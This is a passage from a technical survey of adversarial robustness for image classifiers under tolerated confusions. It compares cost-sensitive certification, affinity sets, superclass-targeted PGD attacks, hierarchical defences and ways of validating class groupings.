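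Their CIFAR-10 experiments treat cats as the sensitive class. The table shows the share of cat pictures that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against the listed errors, at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5.

| Costly answers for a cat | Trained on noisy images only | Best method that gives cats extra weight | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| any other class | 22.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| bird, deer or dog | 33.6% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
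| dog | 50.4% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

The first column of results isolates the effect of narrowing the list of costly answers, which Leino and Fredrikson's experiments mixed with the effect of training. Training in this column ignores the costs, and overall accuracy is 65.4% in all three rows, so narrowing the list is enough to more than double the certified share. The other columns add the effect of training that takes the costs into account. When every mistake about a cat is costly, giving cats extra weight does almost as well as Margin-CS. Margin-CS has a clearer advantage when only one kind of mistake is costly.

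Overall accuracy does not show how much worse the network became at classifying dogs. Compared with a network trained to enlarge all radii equally, Margin-CS cut the error rate on unperturbed cats from 40.1% to 11.1%. But the share of dogs labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, while the share given some other wrong label fell from 17.4% to 9.2%, so the total error rate on dogs rose from 31% to 53.5%. The matrix assigned a cost to mistakes about cats and none to mistakes about dogs, so the easiest way to avoid mistakes about cats was to label more animals as cats. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable under their matrix, though they suggest more balanced training as future work.

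They compared Margin-CS directly with Zhang and Evans's method at a radius of 0.25, counting only one mistake as costly, a cat taken for a dog. The certified share was 93.5% for Margin-CS and 92.4% for the older method, but overall accuracy was 80.9% against 61.2%. Smoothing also scales to images that the older method can't handle. On ImageNet, with street signs as the sensitive class, Margin-CS certified 84% of them, compared with 70% for the best training method that ignored costs. Accuracy over all classes fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. For traffic lights, extra weighting did best, at 78% against 76% for Margin-CS.

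The medical experiment uses HAM10k, a set of about 10,000 photographs of pigmented skin lesions. Xin and colleagues grouped its seven diagnoses into benign and malignant, and weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Training | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Precision | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 82.9% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 11.8% |
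| All radii enlarged equally | 82.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 52.0% | 34.4% |

Precision is the share of "malignant" answers that are right, and the last column apparently covers malignant lesions only. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the groupwise radius equals the standard one by the theorem. The improvement must therefore come from training and not from a less strict certificate. The improvement is large, but the result is not usable in a clinic because Margin-CS still misses almost six in ten malignant lesions. The reported rates also imply that about 17% of the lesions were malignant, so labeling every lesion benign would give about the same accuracy.

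A test with all seven diagnoses would have shown more about the value of the matrix, because the matrix could then have assigned zero cost to confusing one benign lesion with another. The work of controlling every mistake separately can grow with the square of the number of classes. Xin and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because people usually care about a few critical mistakes.

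### A larger radius between unlike classes

Wang and colleagues express degrees of importance as distances. They require robustness to large changes when the classes are in dissimilar groups, and to small changes or none when the classes are in the same group. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, clustering produced two groups, the four vehicle classes and the six animal classes. Affinity sets resemble the special case in which the required distance within a group is zero.

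Their first method trains one network with a two-part loss. For a training image of class $y$, a bound-propagation method computes a lower limit $\underline{m}_i(\varepsilon)$ on how far $y$ leads class $i$ under any change of size $\varepsilon$. The outer part of the loss uses the large radius and only the classes outside the group of $y$. The inner part uses the small radius and only the other classes in the group:

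$$L = L_{\text{outer}}(\varepsilon_{\text{large}}) + L_{\text{inner}}(\varepsilon_{\text{small}}).$$

For a picture of a car, the outer part penalises the network if a large change to the picture could make an animal class score higher than car. The inner part penalises it if a small change could make airplane, ship or truck score higher. Both parts can use the same bounding procedure, so training takes about as much computation as it does with a single radius.

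The second method builds a tree of classifiers. The first network separates animals from vehicles, the next might divide vehicles into {airplane, ship} and {car, truck}, and a last one distinguishes cars from trucks. Each network can have its own radius, as long as it is no larger than the radius of the network above it. The final answer always lies in the group selected by the first network, so if that selection is stable, the whole tree satisfies set containment, even if the later networks are fragile.

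These were the results on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255, with robustness between the groups as the goal:

| Method | Error on clean images | Verified between-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, same radius for every pair | 57.10% | 24.60% |
| Two-part loss | 43.66% | 25.32% |
| Tree, every network robust | 58.75% | 20.28% |
| Tree, only the first network robust | 26.21% | 20.28% |

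Verified between-group error is the share of images for which the method can't guarantee the correct choice between animal and vehicle. The two-part loss lowered the clean error by more than 13 points and left the verified between-group error almost unchanged. The tree did better on both measures, and its clean error was within five points of the 21.53% for a network with no robustness training. The two trees share their first network, so the whole gap between their clean errors comes from dropping robustness within the groups.

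These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The networks had only four layers, and an error of 20.28% is a modest result for a two-way choice in which always answering "animal" would be wrong 40% of the time. The tree also used nine networks while the baseline used one, but size alone doesn't explain the tree's advantage, because the baseline's clean error was still 57.48% with a network about fifty times as large.

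When Wang and colleagues added a small radius of 2/255 for splits within a group, except the last choice between two classes, the tree's clean error rose from 26.21% to 36.79%. That was still lower than the 44.25% error of a baseline trained at 2/255 throughout, which offered far less protection between groups.

Deep trees also accumulate errors. If seven networks in a row are each right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time. On CIFAR-100, at a radius of 2/255, a robust tree seven levels deep had a clean error of 86.67%, worse than the baseline's 68.98%. The best version, which was also the closest to plain sets, kept only the first robust split and used an ordinary network for each final choice. This reduced the clean error to 42.66%, with the same guarantee for the first split.

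### When plain sets are enough

A distance is easier to interpret than a cost. A required radius of 8/255 between two classes applies to every certified input, whereas an average cost can fall even if one class has become less safe, because another has become safer. But a rule that relaxes the radius for similar classes gives the least protection where a forager needs it most, between a deadly mushroom and its edible lookalike.

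Plain sets suit problems with many classes where confusing two classes does about the same harm in either direction, such as identifying trees or dog breeds. Experts can discuss the groups one by one, and the system can show its user the possible answers. A cost matrix is worth building when mistakes in one direction cause most of the harm and someone can justify the numbers, as with a cancer test. Zeros and ones are often enough, because people agree more easily on which mistake is worse than on whether it is ten or twenty times worse.

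A matrix can even be shorter than a list of sets if only a few mistakes matter. Someone certifying a classifier with a thousand classes might forbid five confusions and leave every other entry at zero. The risk is that a mistake nobody considered also stays at zero, so training doesn't penalize it and may produce more of it, as happened with the dogs. With affinity sets, a class that nobody groups with another can instead stand alone in its set, which gives it full local robustness.

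## Attacks that try to leave the permitted set

Practitioners rarely use certified networks, so they usually test whether an attacker can push a network's prediction outside the permitted set by attacking the network. The result depends heavily on the attack's objective. Standard attacks try to produce any wrong class, and the class they produce is often one the set permits.

### Where an ordinary attack ends up

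The most common test is projected gradient descent (PGD). Like the attack of Kurakin and colleagues, it changes every pixel in small steps without leaving the radius, but it starts from a random point. In the untargeted version, each step raises the network's loss, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. For a photograph of an oak, once the probability of oak falls far enough, the network predicts the next most likely class, which is probably another tree. Further steps may only raise the probability of that second tree, because this also raises the loss.

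Ma and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. It made an ordinary network misclassify every test picture, but for 79.73% of them the network mistook an animal for another animal or a vehicle for another vehicle. When they aimed the attack at the other group instead, it succeeded on every picture, so the first result overstates the network's robustness between the two groups.

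The same thing happens on ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues collected 289,244 altered pictures that fooled a network other than the one they were made for. About 71% were classified as one of the five classes that the network had ranked highest for the original picture. Of those made from canine pictures, 84.6% were still classified as canines. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, which makes this easy, but 51.3% of those made from feline pictures also stayed within the 13 feline classes.

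### Trying every class outside the superclass

Ma and colleagues therefore defined a narrower target. Let $x$ be an image with true fine class $y^*$ and true superclass $z^*$. An altered image $x'$ is a hierarchical adversarial example if it meets four conditions:

- The network classifies the original correctly: $F(x) = y^*$.
- People cannot tell $x'$ from $x$. In practice, a limit on the size of the change replaces this condition.
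- The network gets the altered image wrong: $F(x') \ne y^*$.
- The wrong answer lies outside the true superclass: $F(x') \notin z^*$.

The fourth condition implies the third, so hierarchical adversarial examples are a special case of ordinary ones. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) had already used 11 broad groups of ImageNet classes and barred an attack from choosing a label in the same group as the original. The paper also mentions a grouping by consequences, which divides photographs of places into private and non-private scenes.

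To find hierarchical adversarial examples, Ma and colleagues pick a class $\hat{y}$ outside the true superclass and run a targeted version of PGD:

$$x_{j+1} = \Pi\left\{x_j - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x_j, \hat{y})\big)\right\}.$$

Here $\ell(x_j, \hat{y})$ is the loss for the target class, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back within the radius. If the network ends up predicting $\hat{y}$, the attack succeeds and stops. Otherwise it tries the next class outside the superclass, until none is left. CIFAR-100 has 95 such classes for every image, so with 200 steps per class, the attack takes 19,000 steps before it fails on an image.

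They call this a worst-case attack, meaning the worst case for the defender. Carlini and Wagner use "best case" for almost the same procedure, because it finds the target easiest for the attacker to reach.

The table shows superclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 8/255, with 200 steps per attack. Adversarial training replaces the training images with attacked versions. TRADES keeps the clean images and penalises the network when its output changes under attack.

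| Training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Worst-case targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.57% | 24.94% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | 69.81% | 37.02% | 24.00% |
| Adversarial, random targets outside the superclass | 75.02% | 40.84% | 21.00% |
| TRADES | 67.67% | 41.27% | 28.80% |

Running the untargeted attack for longer doesn't close the gap. Against the standard network, the result was 24.84% after 50 steps and 24.94% after 200. Ma and colleagues ran the targeted attack on only 1,000 random test images because it took so much computation, but the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points, far less than the differences of 12 points or more between the last two columns.

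The third row shows how the weaker test can mislead a developer. Training against random targets outside the superclass beats ordinary adversarial training by almost four points under the untargeted attack, but is three points behind under the worst-case attack. With 20-step $L_2$ attacks at a radius of 0.5, it is less than a point behind under the untargeted attack and more than four points behind under the worst-case one. Ma and colleagues note that an attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, so the lowest result is the best estimate. Even their own attack may slightly overstate robustness, since it counts a success only when the network predicts the targeted class, so a run aimed at "tank" that ends at "rocket" doesn't count.

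When affinity sets are disjoint, this attack tests set containment, the property that no permitted change moves the prediction out of its affinity set. Overlapping sets, such as the pairs of steering advisories in ACAS Xu, need a different search because two individually permitted changes can together break containment. The attack would have to collect every answer it can reach from an input and check whether a single affinity set contains them all. Affinity robustness can also fail while the prediction stays inside the set, because the group of top-ranked classes may change. An attack that checks only the top class won't detect this.

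### Faster searches

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, checked these findings on other networks and looked for attacks that needed less computation. On CIFAR-100, their adversarially trained network kept a superclass accuracy of 43.1% under an untargeted attack and 25.4% when they targeted every outside class in turn. Ma and colleagues had apparently tried the classes in no particular order. Kumano and colleagues started with those that scored highest on the original image, since these are usually the easiest to reach.

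| Outside classes tried | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, time | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest-scoring only | 28.2% | 1 min | 27.5% | 2 min |
| top 3 | 26.1% | 4 min | 22.5% | 6 min |
| top 5 | 25.7% | 7 min | 21.9% | 9 min |
| all, highest first | 25.4% | 138 min | 20.6% | 1,530 min |
| all, unsorted | 25.4% | 170 min | 20.6% | 2,030 min |

Targeting only the five most likely classes does nearly all the damage in a small fraction of the time. The untargeted attack comes closer to these results on ImageNet, where it left 26.1%, because the superclasses there contain fewer than two classes on average, so an attack that changes the predicted class almost always leaves the superclass.

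They also tried to leave the superclass in a single run. If $S$ is the true superclass, one version of this attack maximises

$$\max_{i \notin S} f_i(x') - \max_{i \in S} f_i(x'),$$

the lead of the best outside class over the best inside class. The lead is positive exactly when the prediction has left $S$. The best single-run attacks lowered accuracy to 26.3% on CIFAR-100 and 21.7% on ImageNet in a minute or two. A more obvious idea, adding up the ordinary losses of all classes in the superclass, worked badly. Each loss falls as its own class becomes more probable, so raising the loss for oak pushes probability towards the other classes, including maple, while raising the loss for maple pushes it back towards oak.

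Kumano and colleagues recommend the fast attacks as the standard test, so that groups without much computing power can take part. A result from Ma and colleagues is a reason to keep the slow, target-by-target attack as a final check. They trained two small CIFAR-10 networks adversarially, one with the ordinary loss and one with an extra penalty for probability outside the true superclass. Under a single-run attack on the combined loss, the network with the penalty scored 81.12% and the other scored 77.97%, so the penalty seemed to help. Under the target-by-target attack, the network with the penalty scored 22.34% and the other scored 77.44%. The losses that Kumano and colleagues found best might also have exposed the weak network, but someone choosing a test in advance couldn't count on that.

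### Separate coarse and fine networks

As a defence, Ma and colleagues propose splitting the task between several networks. One network estimates the probability of each superclass. For each superclass, another network estimates the probabilities of the fine classes inside it. The system multiplies the two:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ is the superclass that contains $y$. They train every component network to resist attacks and call the whole a hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network. For CIFAR-100 it consists of 21 networks.

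Their abstract reports a significant improvement in robustness on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the superclass accuracies under the worst-case attack at a radius of 8/255:

| Dataset | Training | One network | HAR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 72.00% | 79.52% | 7.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.76% | 81.23% | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-100, 25 classes | adversarial | 42.20% | 52.32% | 10.12 |
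| CIFAR-100, 25 classes | TRADES | 48.04% | 58.96% | 10.92 |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | adversarial | 24.00% | 24.40% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | TRADES | 28.80% | 28.90% | 0.10 |

On the full CIFAR-100, the gains were four images and one image out of 1,000, well within sampling error. Accuracy on clean images fell by much more with either kind of training, by about ten points for fine classes and four or five for superclasses. The HAR network also had about four times as many parameters as the single network.

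Most of HAR's 7.5-point advantage in the CIFAR-10 appendix comes from using smaller networks. The single network in that comparison is a ResNet34, while HAR uses three much smaller ResNet10s. In the penalty experiment, a single ResNet10 with ordinary adversarial training reached 77.44%. Switching to a smaller network therefore accounts for 5.4 of the 7.5 points, which leaves about two points for the split.

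The strongest evidence for the claim of significant improvement comes from the 25-class version of CIFAR-100. The ten-point gain on that dataset is too large for chance, although the paper has no small single network to compare it with. The claim may hold for that dataset, but the evidence is weak on CIFAR-10, and there is none on the full CIFAR-100.

This may be partly due to a weakness in the design, which multiplies the coarse and fine networks' probabilities. Suppose the coarse network gives trees a probability of 0.5 and flowers 0.4. The tree network's highest probability is 0.3, for oak, while the flower network gives tulip 0.9. The products are 0.15 for oak and 0.36 for tulip, so the system outputs "tulip" even though the coarse network gave trees the higher probability. An attacker can therefore move the prediction out of the superclass by attacking the fine networks, even if the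 coarse network is robust.

When Ma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained HAR network through its coarse network alone, with 20 steps per target, it scored 29.96%, compared with 25.80% under attacks through the whole system. With TRADES, the two attacks were about equally strong. In the tree of classifiers that Wang and colleagues built, the later networks cannot change the first network's decision, so attacks cannot leave the permitted set through them.

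### Measuring how far the answer moved

Superclass accuracy counts every prediction outside the group as equally bad. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) instead uses a tree of classes to grade mistakes. Its dataset, iNaturalist-H, has photographs of 1,010 species, arranged by genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. The severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest group containing both the true species and the predicted one. Confusing two species of the same genus counts as 1, species from two genera of the same family as 2, and an animal with a plant as 7.

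They built three attacks, each with an adjustable height $h$. With $h = 3$, the level of orders, the attacks work as follows:

- The lower attack compares the true species only with others in the same order and tries to make one of them overtake it.
- The greater attack compares it only with species at distance 3 or more.
- The node attack tries to make the whole order lose to another order. It represents each order by its highest-scoring species.

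The greater attack can push a bird class below a distant mushroom class and still fail to leave the permitted set, because a closely related bird class may rank above both. The node attack fixes this problem.

Their defence is a curriculum. The network first learns to separate the broadest groups while under attack, then the groups at the next level down, and so on to species. At each new level, every class starts with a copy of its parent group's weights. The network reaches the species level after 35% of the training and spends the rest there.

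The table gives validation results for networks trained and attacked at an $L_\infty$ radius of 4/255, with $h = 3$. Accuracy refers to the exact species, and severity is averaged over all misclassified pictures.

| Attack | Accuracy, no curriculum | Severity, no curriculum | Accuracy, curriculum | Severity, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.40% | 3.21 | 32.84% | 3.04 |
| ordinary PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 13.36% | 3.06 |
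| lower | 13.80% | 3.02 | 15.36% | 2.86 |
| greater | 15.07% | 3.33 | 16.47% | 3.19 |
| node | 16.39% | 3.41 | 17.58% | 3.27 |
| node, with AutoAttack | 16.65% | 4.32 | 17.77% | 4.21 |

Ordinary PGD caused many more mistakes, but on average they were no worse than those the network made without an attack. The node attack fooled the network less often, but in a separate comparison that counted only successful attacks, its mistakes were between 0.86 and 1.67 levels worse than those of ordinary PGD. Much of this difference doesn't show in the table because its averages include pictures that the network had misclassified before the attack. The last row combines the node attack with AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. The combined attack also alters pictures on which the network had the wrong species but the right order, which helps explain the jump to 4.32.

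The curriculum helped slightly against every attack. On the test set, accuracy rose by 1.45 to 1.91 points on average, depending on the attack, and severity fell by 0.16 to 0.18, about a sixth of a level. Most of the benefit came from learning the broad groups first. In one experiment, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 11.07% without the curriculum, 11.90% with new random weights at each level, and 12.15% with copied weights.

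Average severity can't replace a permitted set because it doesn't show how severe individual mistakes are. A network whose mistakes all have severity 4 has the same average as one whose mistakes are split evenly between severities 1 and 7, but only the second confuses animals with plants. Severity based on a biological tree also reflects how closely species are related, not how dangerous it is to confuse them. Mistaking a death cap for the edible Caesar's mushroom gets the lowest severity because the two share a genus.

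### Attacks on superclasses in 2026

The newest results concern models that match pictures with text. CLIP, the best known, turns pictures and phrases into vectors and classifies a picture by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a wolf", whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Further training on attacked pictures can make such a model more robust. Dong and colleagues found that this training usually considers only fine classes, and they tested attacks that target superclasses instead.

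The paper's own method trains on several levels of a class tree at once, using superclasses from WordNet or a language model. It places the vectors in a ball with hyperbolic geometry, where space grows very quickly towards the edge. This suits a tree, which has few branches near the root and many near the leaves. General terms such as "canine" go nearer the centre and specific ones such as "wolf" nearer the edge. No photograph shows a canine in general, so the method averages the vectors of wolves and dogs to get a vector for "canine".

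The method trains the model to resist a single change to each picture, chosen to cause as much error as possible across all levels, with more weight on the finer ones. Finding a separate change for every level took twice as long and lowered average accuracy under PGD from 44.34% to 42.35%.

The following figures are for AutoAttack at an $L_\infty$ radius of 1/255. TeCoA, the baseline, trains only on fine classes. The second method adds superclasses without the hyperbolic geometry.

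| Measure | TeCoA | Superclasses, ordinary geometry | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine accuracy, no attack | 52.62% | 53.24% | 62.14% |
| Fine accuracy, attack on fine classes | 37.62% | 38.16% | 42.72% |
| Superclass accuracy, no attack | 61.80% | 68.31% | 71.68% |
| Superclass accuracy, attack on fine classes | 55.27% | 63.94% | 66.40% |
| Superclass accuracy, attack on superclasses | 47.20% | 55.38% | 57.13% |

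An attack on the fine classes lowered the baseline's superclass accuracy by 6.5 points, and an attack on the superclasses lowered it by 14.6. The ordinary test, which attacks the fine classes, still misses more than half of that larger drop, five years after Ma and colleagues and with a very different kind of model.

Dong and colleagues conclude that robustness learned on fine classes fails to carry over to superclasses, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The baseline lost 14.6 points of superclass accuracy to the attack on superclasses and 15.0 points of fine accuracy to the attack it was trained for, so it was no more fragile at the higher level. Their own method also lost 14.6 points of superclass accuracy. It scores ten points higher under attack because its superclass accuracy is also ten points higher without an attack. The improvement in accuracy is useful, but it doesn't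 show that the model is harder to push out of a superclass. Adding superclasses in ordinary geometry already brought 8.2 of the ten points.

One related figure looks wrong. Dong and colleagues' model had a fine-class accuracy of 63.34% on pictures made to attack its superclasses, which is higher than its 62.14% on clean pictures. The paper doesn't explain how an attack could have improved the model's accuracy.

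On fine classes, the method averaged 44.34% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack across 15 datasets, slightly ahead of its strongest competitor, the 2025 method AoS, at 43.88%. Training on five trees instead of one raised the method's accuracy to 45.39%. These results are for a radius one-eighth of the one Ma and colleagues used. When Dong and colleagues trained and attacked at 4/255, average accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.71%.

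### Attacking the coarse stage

If a first network chooses the group outright and a second chooses the class within it, an attacker can leave the group only by fooling the first. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposed building classifiers this way so that developers can concentrate their defences on the first stage. For road signs, the first stage determines the shape from laser measurements instead of the camera picture. Stickers on a stop sign can make a camera-based network read it as a speed limit, but the laser measurements still show an octagon. Few if any other American signs are octagonal, so the attacker has almost no other class to target. For identifying speakers by voice, the first stage predicts gender with randomized smoothing, so its answer can be certified.

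The protection depends entirely on that first stage. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attacked a two-stage ImageNet classifier. Its coarse network had no special defence and sorted pictures into eight groups, such as bird, vehicle and clothes, with 96% accuracy. The attack uses a heatmap of the pixels that contribute most to a decision, and changes the picture so that the network relies on other pixels. In one example, the network switches from relying on a car to relying on the person sitting in it, and its answer changes from "vehicle" to "clothes".

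They also adapted two standard attacks, and both fooled the coarse network on all 1,000 test pictures. One of them, DeepFool, searches for a very small change that fools the network. The changes that moved a picture into another group had an average $L_2$ size of 0.45% of the picture's own, compared with 0.20% for changes that altered the fine class but kept the group. Leaving the group therefore took a change about twice as large as moving within it, though still a very small one.

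An attacker may also have practical reasons to aim at broad groups. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes attacks on systems that give texts detailed labels. The attacker trains a stand-in model on a few broad labels, such as positive, neutral and negative, and alters a sentence until the stand-in's label changes. The detailed system often mislabels the altered sentence too, since a text that no longer seems positive should also lose its specific positive label. Unlike ordinary attacks on pictures, which tend to end at a similar class, this one aims to cross between broad groups even when any wrong label would satisfy the attacker.

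## How a choice of sets can be validated

An affinity certificate proves that a model's answer stays inside a set, but it doesn't show that confusion within that set is acceptable. The usual scores don't help, because they are biased towards larger sets. For a given network, adding a class to an affinity set or merging two sets never turns a certified input into a rejected one. If all the classes are in one set, every classifier has an affinity VRA of 100% and rejects nothing.

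Support for the sets therefore has to come from elsewhere, and four questions can supply it.

| Question | What a yes would show | What researchers have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on the sets? | The sets reflect more than one person's opinion | Built taxonomies and scores, but not measured agreement on which confusions to tolerate |
| Would the user act the same way on every class in a set? | Confusion within the set does little harm in that use | Written down the actions for some medical tasks, but not to check affinity sets |
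| Does the model confuse the classes in a set? | The relaxation can prevent rejections | Mapped confusions under attack on several image datasets |
| Do the sets beat shuffled sets of the same sizes? | The gain depends on which classes are together | Compared real and shuffled class trees in other tasks, but not for affinity certificates |

Confusion between two classes can be permitted because experts agree that the classes are similar or because both call for the same action. If a model often confuses the classes, or if the chosen sets outperform shuffled ones, that shows only that permitting the confusion would improve the measured results.

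### Agreement among experts

No known study has asked experts individually which confusions they would tolerate from a model and then compared their answers. Medical panels have measured or negotiated agreement on diagnoses, but two pathologists can agree that a lesion is a melanoma and still disagree about whether it is tolerable for a model to mistake it for a squamous cell carcinoma.

The closest medical evidence is the scoring matrix for the 2021 electrocardiogram competition. *ECG-Mamba*, which describes a newer model for the same task, presents this score as matching expert cardiologists' views. But the matrix doesn't show how much the cardiologists disagreed when drawing it up.

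Measuring agreement on groups requires a correction for chance. Suppose two experts each sort the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five. Each expert then puts 200 of the 4,950 pairs of classes together. Even if the two groupings were unrelated, the experts would agree on about 92% of the pairs, because both would keep most pairs apart.

The adjusted Rand index removes this effect. If $n$ is the number of pairs that both experts put together, the index for groups of equal size is

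$$\frac{n - n_{\text{chance}}}{n_{\max} - n_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Here $n_{\max}$ is 200 and $n_{\text{chance}}$ is about 8. If the experts share 100 pairs, they agree on 96% of all pairs, but the index is only 0.48. An index of zero means agreement is no better than chance. Of the two skin taxonomies, one splits first by cell type and the other by malignancy. Their top-level groupings of mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis and squamous cell carcinoma have no pair in common, so the index is −0.5, which is worse than chance. Four lesions are far too few for a serious estimate, but they show that two defensible taxonomies can disagree completely at a given level.

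*TaxoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can organise research papers as experts do, shows that an uncorrected measure can be misleading. Assigning the papers at random to an expert's category tree still scored 77.29%. The AI models scored 38% to 42%, mainly because they had built different categories.

The adjusted Rand index works only for groups that don't overlap. For overlapping sets, such as those for EuroSAT, experts could accept or reject each proposed set, with some deliberately bad sets mixed in. The question they are asked should also mention the attacker, because a doctor may tolerate a program that confuses two diagnoses in one case out of fifty but not one that lets an attacker choose between them every time.

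### From the answer to the decision

Equal action is easier to check, because somebody can write the actions down. A competition in 2022 for programs that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings offers a case simple enough to follow to the end. *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* describes three possible answers and what follows from each:

- Murmur present: refer the patient to a human expert.
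- Murmur unknown: refer the patient to a human expert.
- Murmur absent: no referral and no treatment.

By this test, "present" and "unknown" may share an affinity set, but "absent" needs its own. Suppose the network scores a recording 2.1 for present, 1.9 for unknown and 0.3 for absent, and an attacker can narrow the gap between any two scores by at most 1. The attacker may be able to push unknown above present, but can't push absent above either. The network can therefore certify {present, unknown}, and the patient gets a referral whichever of the two it predicts.

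A second recording scores 2.0 for unknown, 1.8 for absent and 0.2 for present. A small disturbance could turn a referral into no referral. The network must reject this recording because no affinity set contains both unknown and absent.

A relaxation affects a decision only when the action shared by the classes differs from the response to a rejection. Suppose a careful clinic has a human expert look at every recording that the program rejects. Strict local robustness would reject the first recording, because present leads unknown by only 0.2, so the patient would see an expert even without the set {present, unknown}. The set is safe in this clinic, but it does not change any patient's treatment. If the clinic instead repeated every rejected recording, the set would spare the first patient a repeat session.

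The competition's score treats "present" and "unknown" differently. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, which describes one entry, reports that the organisers used a weighted accuracy, with weights of five for present, three for unknown and one for absent. This score gives no credit for answering "unknown" when a murmur is present, though the patient still gets the referral. The organisers wanted to reward programs for recognising when a recording is too unclear to judge, and that distinction may matter to the expert who receives the patient. Whether the two classes belong in the same set therefore depends on whether one considers only the referral or also what happens after it.

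Even when all the classes in a set lead to the same action, that also doesn't show that the action is right. Listeners can hear a murmur in the recording, but the organisers used a fuller examination, including an ultrasound scan, to decide whether the heart was normal. A program can therefore correctly and robustly answer "murmur absent" for a patient whose heart is abnormal.

### What attacked networks confuse

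Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD at an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and counted how often the prediction changed from each true class to each wrong one. On an adversarially trained network, untargeted attacks easily changed the prediction from one animal to another. The success rate for changing it from a vehicle to an animal fell to almost zero.

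A matching pattern appeared inside the networks. Removing their nonlinear parts left one list of weights for each class, so the lists could be compared by the angles between them. In adversarially trained networks, the lists for two animals pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine close to +1), while the lists for an animal and a vehicle pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine close to −1). The pattern was much weaker in ordinarily trained networks.

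*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* adds that such confusions are roughly symmetric on all six datasets it covers. If attacks often cause cats to be classified as dogs, they also often cause dogs to be classified as cats. Affinity sets suit this pattern because they are also symmetric.

Untargeted attacks show which confusions are likely, but they can miss others that are possible, as the targeted attacks of Ma and colleagues demonstrated. Confusions may also have little to do with the classes themselves. *Analysis and Applications* reports that changing the background of the pictures made the most vulnerable class more robust. A set based on that kind of confusion might group two animals only because they were photographed against similar backgrounds.

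Classes that a model often confuses don't necessarily belong in the same set, because total harm depends on both the number of errors and the harm of each. Suppose a model labels 30 of 100 melanomas as moles and two as squamous cell carcinomas. A set based on these counts would group melanoma with mole. But the 30 patients may go home untreated, while the other two still see a doctor. If the set permits this confusion, an attacker may be able to make the model label all 100 melanomas as moles.

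Confusion counts are still useful for deciding which pairs to examine first. The best counts would come from rejected pictures, since each rejection can be traced to the rival classes that prevented a certificate. Leino and Fredrikson did something similar by eye when they inspected rejected pictures of highways, but nobody has published a full table of such rivals.

### Severity scores and the trees behind them

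Much recent work measures how bad a model's mistakes are, usually by the distance between the correct and predicted classes in a class tree. This score depends on assuming the tree is right, so a good score can't validate the tree.

Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H²EDL*, point out that ordinary accuracy counts calling a melanoma benign the same as confusing two kinds of mole. Their model makes a separate decision at each branch of the class tree and estimates how much evidence supports it. When it misclassified photographs of aircraft, it still got the manufacturer right 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary network of similar accuracy. But the manufacturer is an odd measure of severity, because a Boeing 737 looks more like an Airbus A320 than like a Boeing 747, yet confusing the two Boeings counts as the milder error. On skin lesions, only 30% of the model's mistakes stayed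 in the right group at the second-broadest level of the tree.

Training can also change how well a set fits. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two models on 219 pictures of diatoms, which are microscopic algae. Both misidentified the species in 67 pictures. The model trained on the whole taxonomy still chose the right genus in 62 of those cases (92.5%), and the model trained on species alone did so in 45 (67.2%). Counting any answer in the right genus as correct would give the first model 98% and the second 90%. Evidence that a set matches one model's confusions therefore may not apply to another model.

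*When Labels Have Structure* (2026) builds the class tree into the training loss and tests the result on three datasets with six network designs. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) lets testers set the penalties for different errors and acknowledges that a different hierarchy would imply a different error impact. Both papers start from a hierarchy already chosen.

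Average severity can also improve for a bad reason. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) trained networks on 1,010 species by giving related species a share of the credit for each picture. These are some of the results, with severity measured in levels of the tree:

| Training | Pictures misclassified | Severity per mistake | Severity per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Small share for related species | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
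| Larger share for related species | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

The network in the last row has the lowest severity per mistake, but it makes so many more mistakes that its severity per picture is the highest of the three. Affinity VRA has a similar weakness, since it can rise while the model gets worse at telling apart the classes within each set. Reporting ordinary VRA for the same network would show when this happens.

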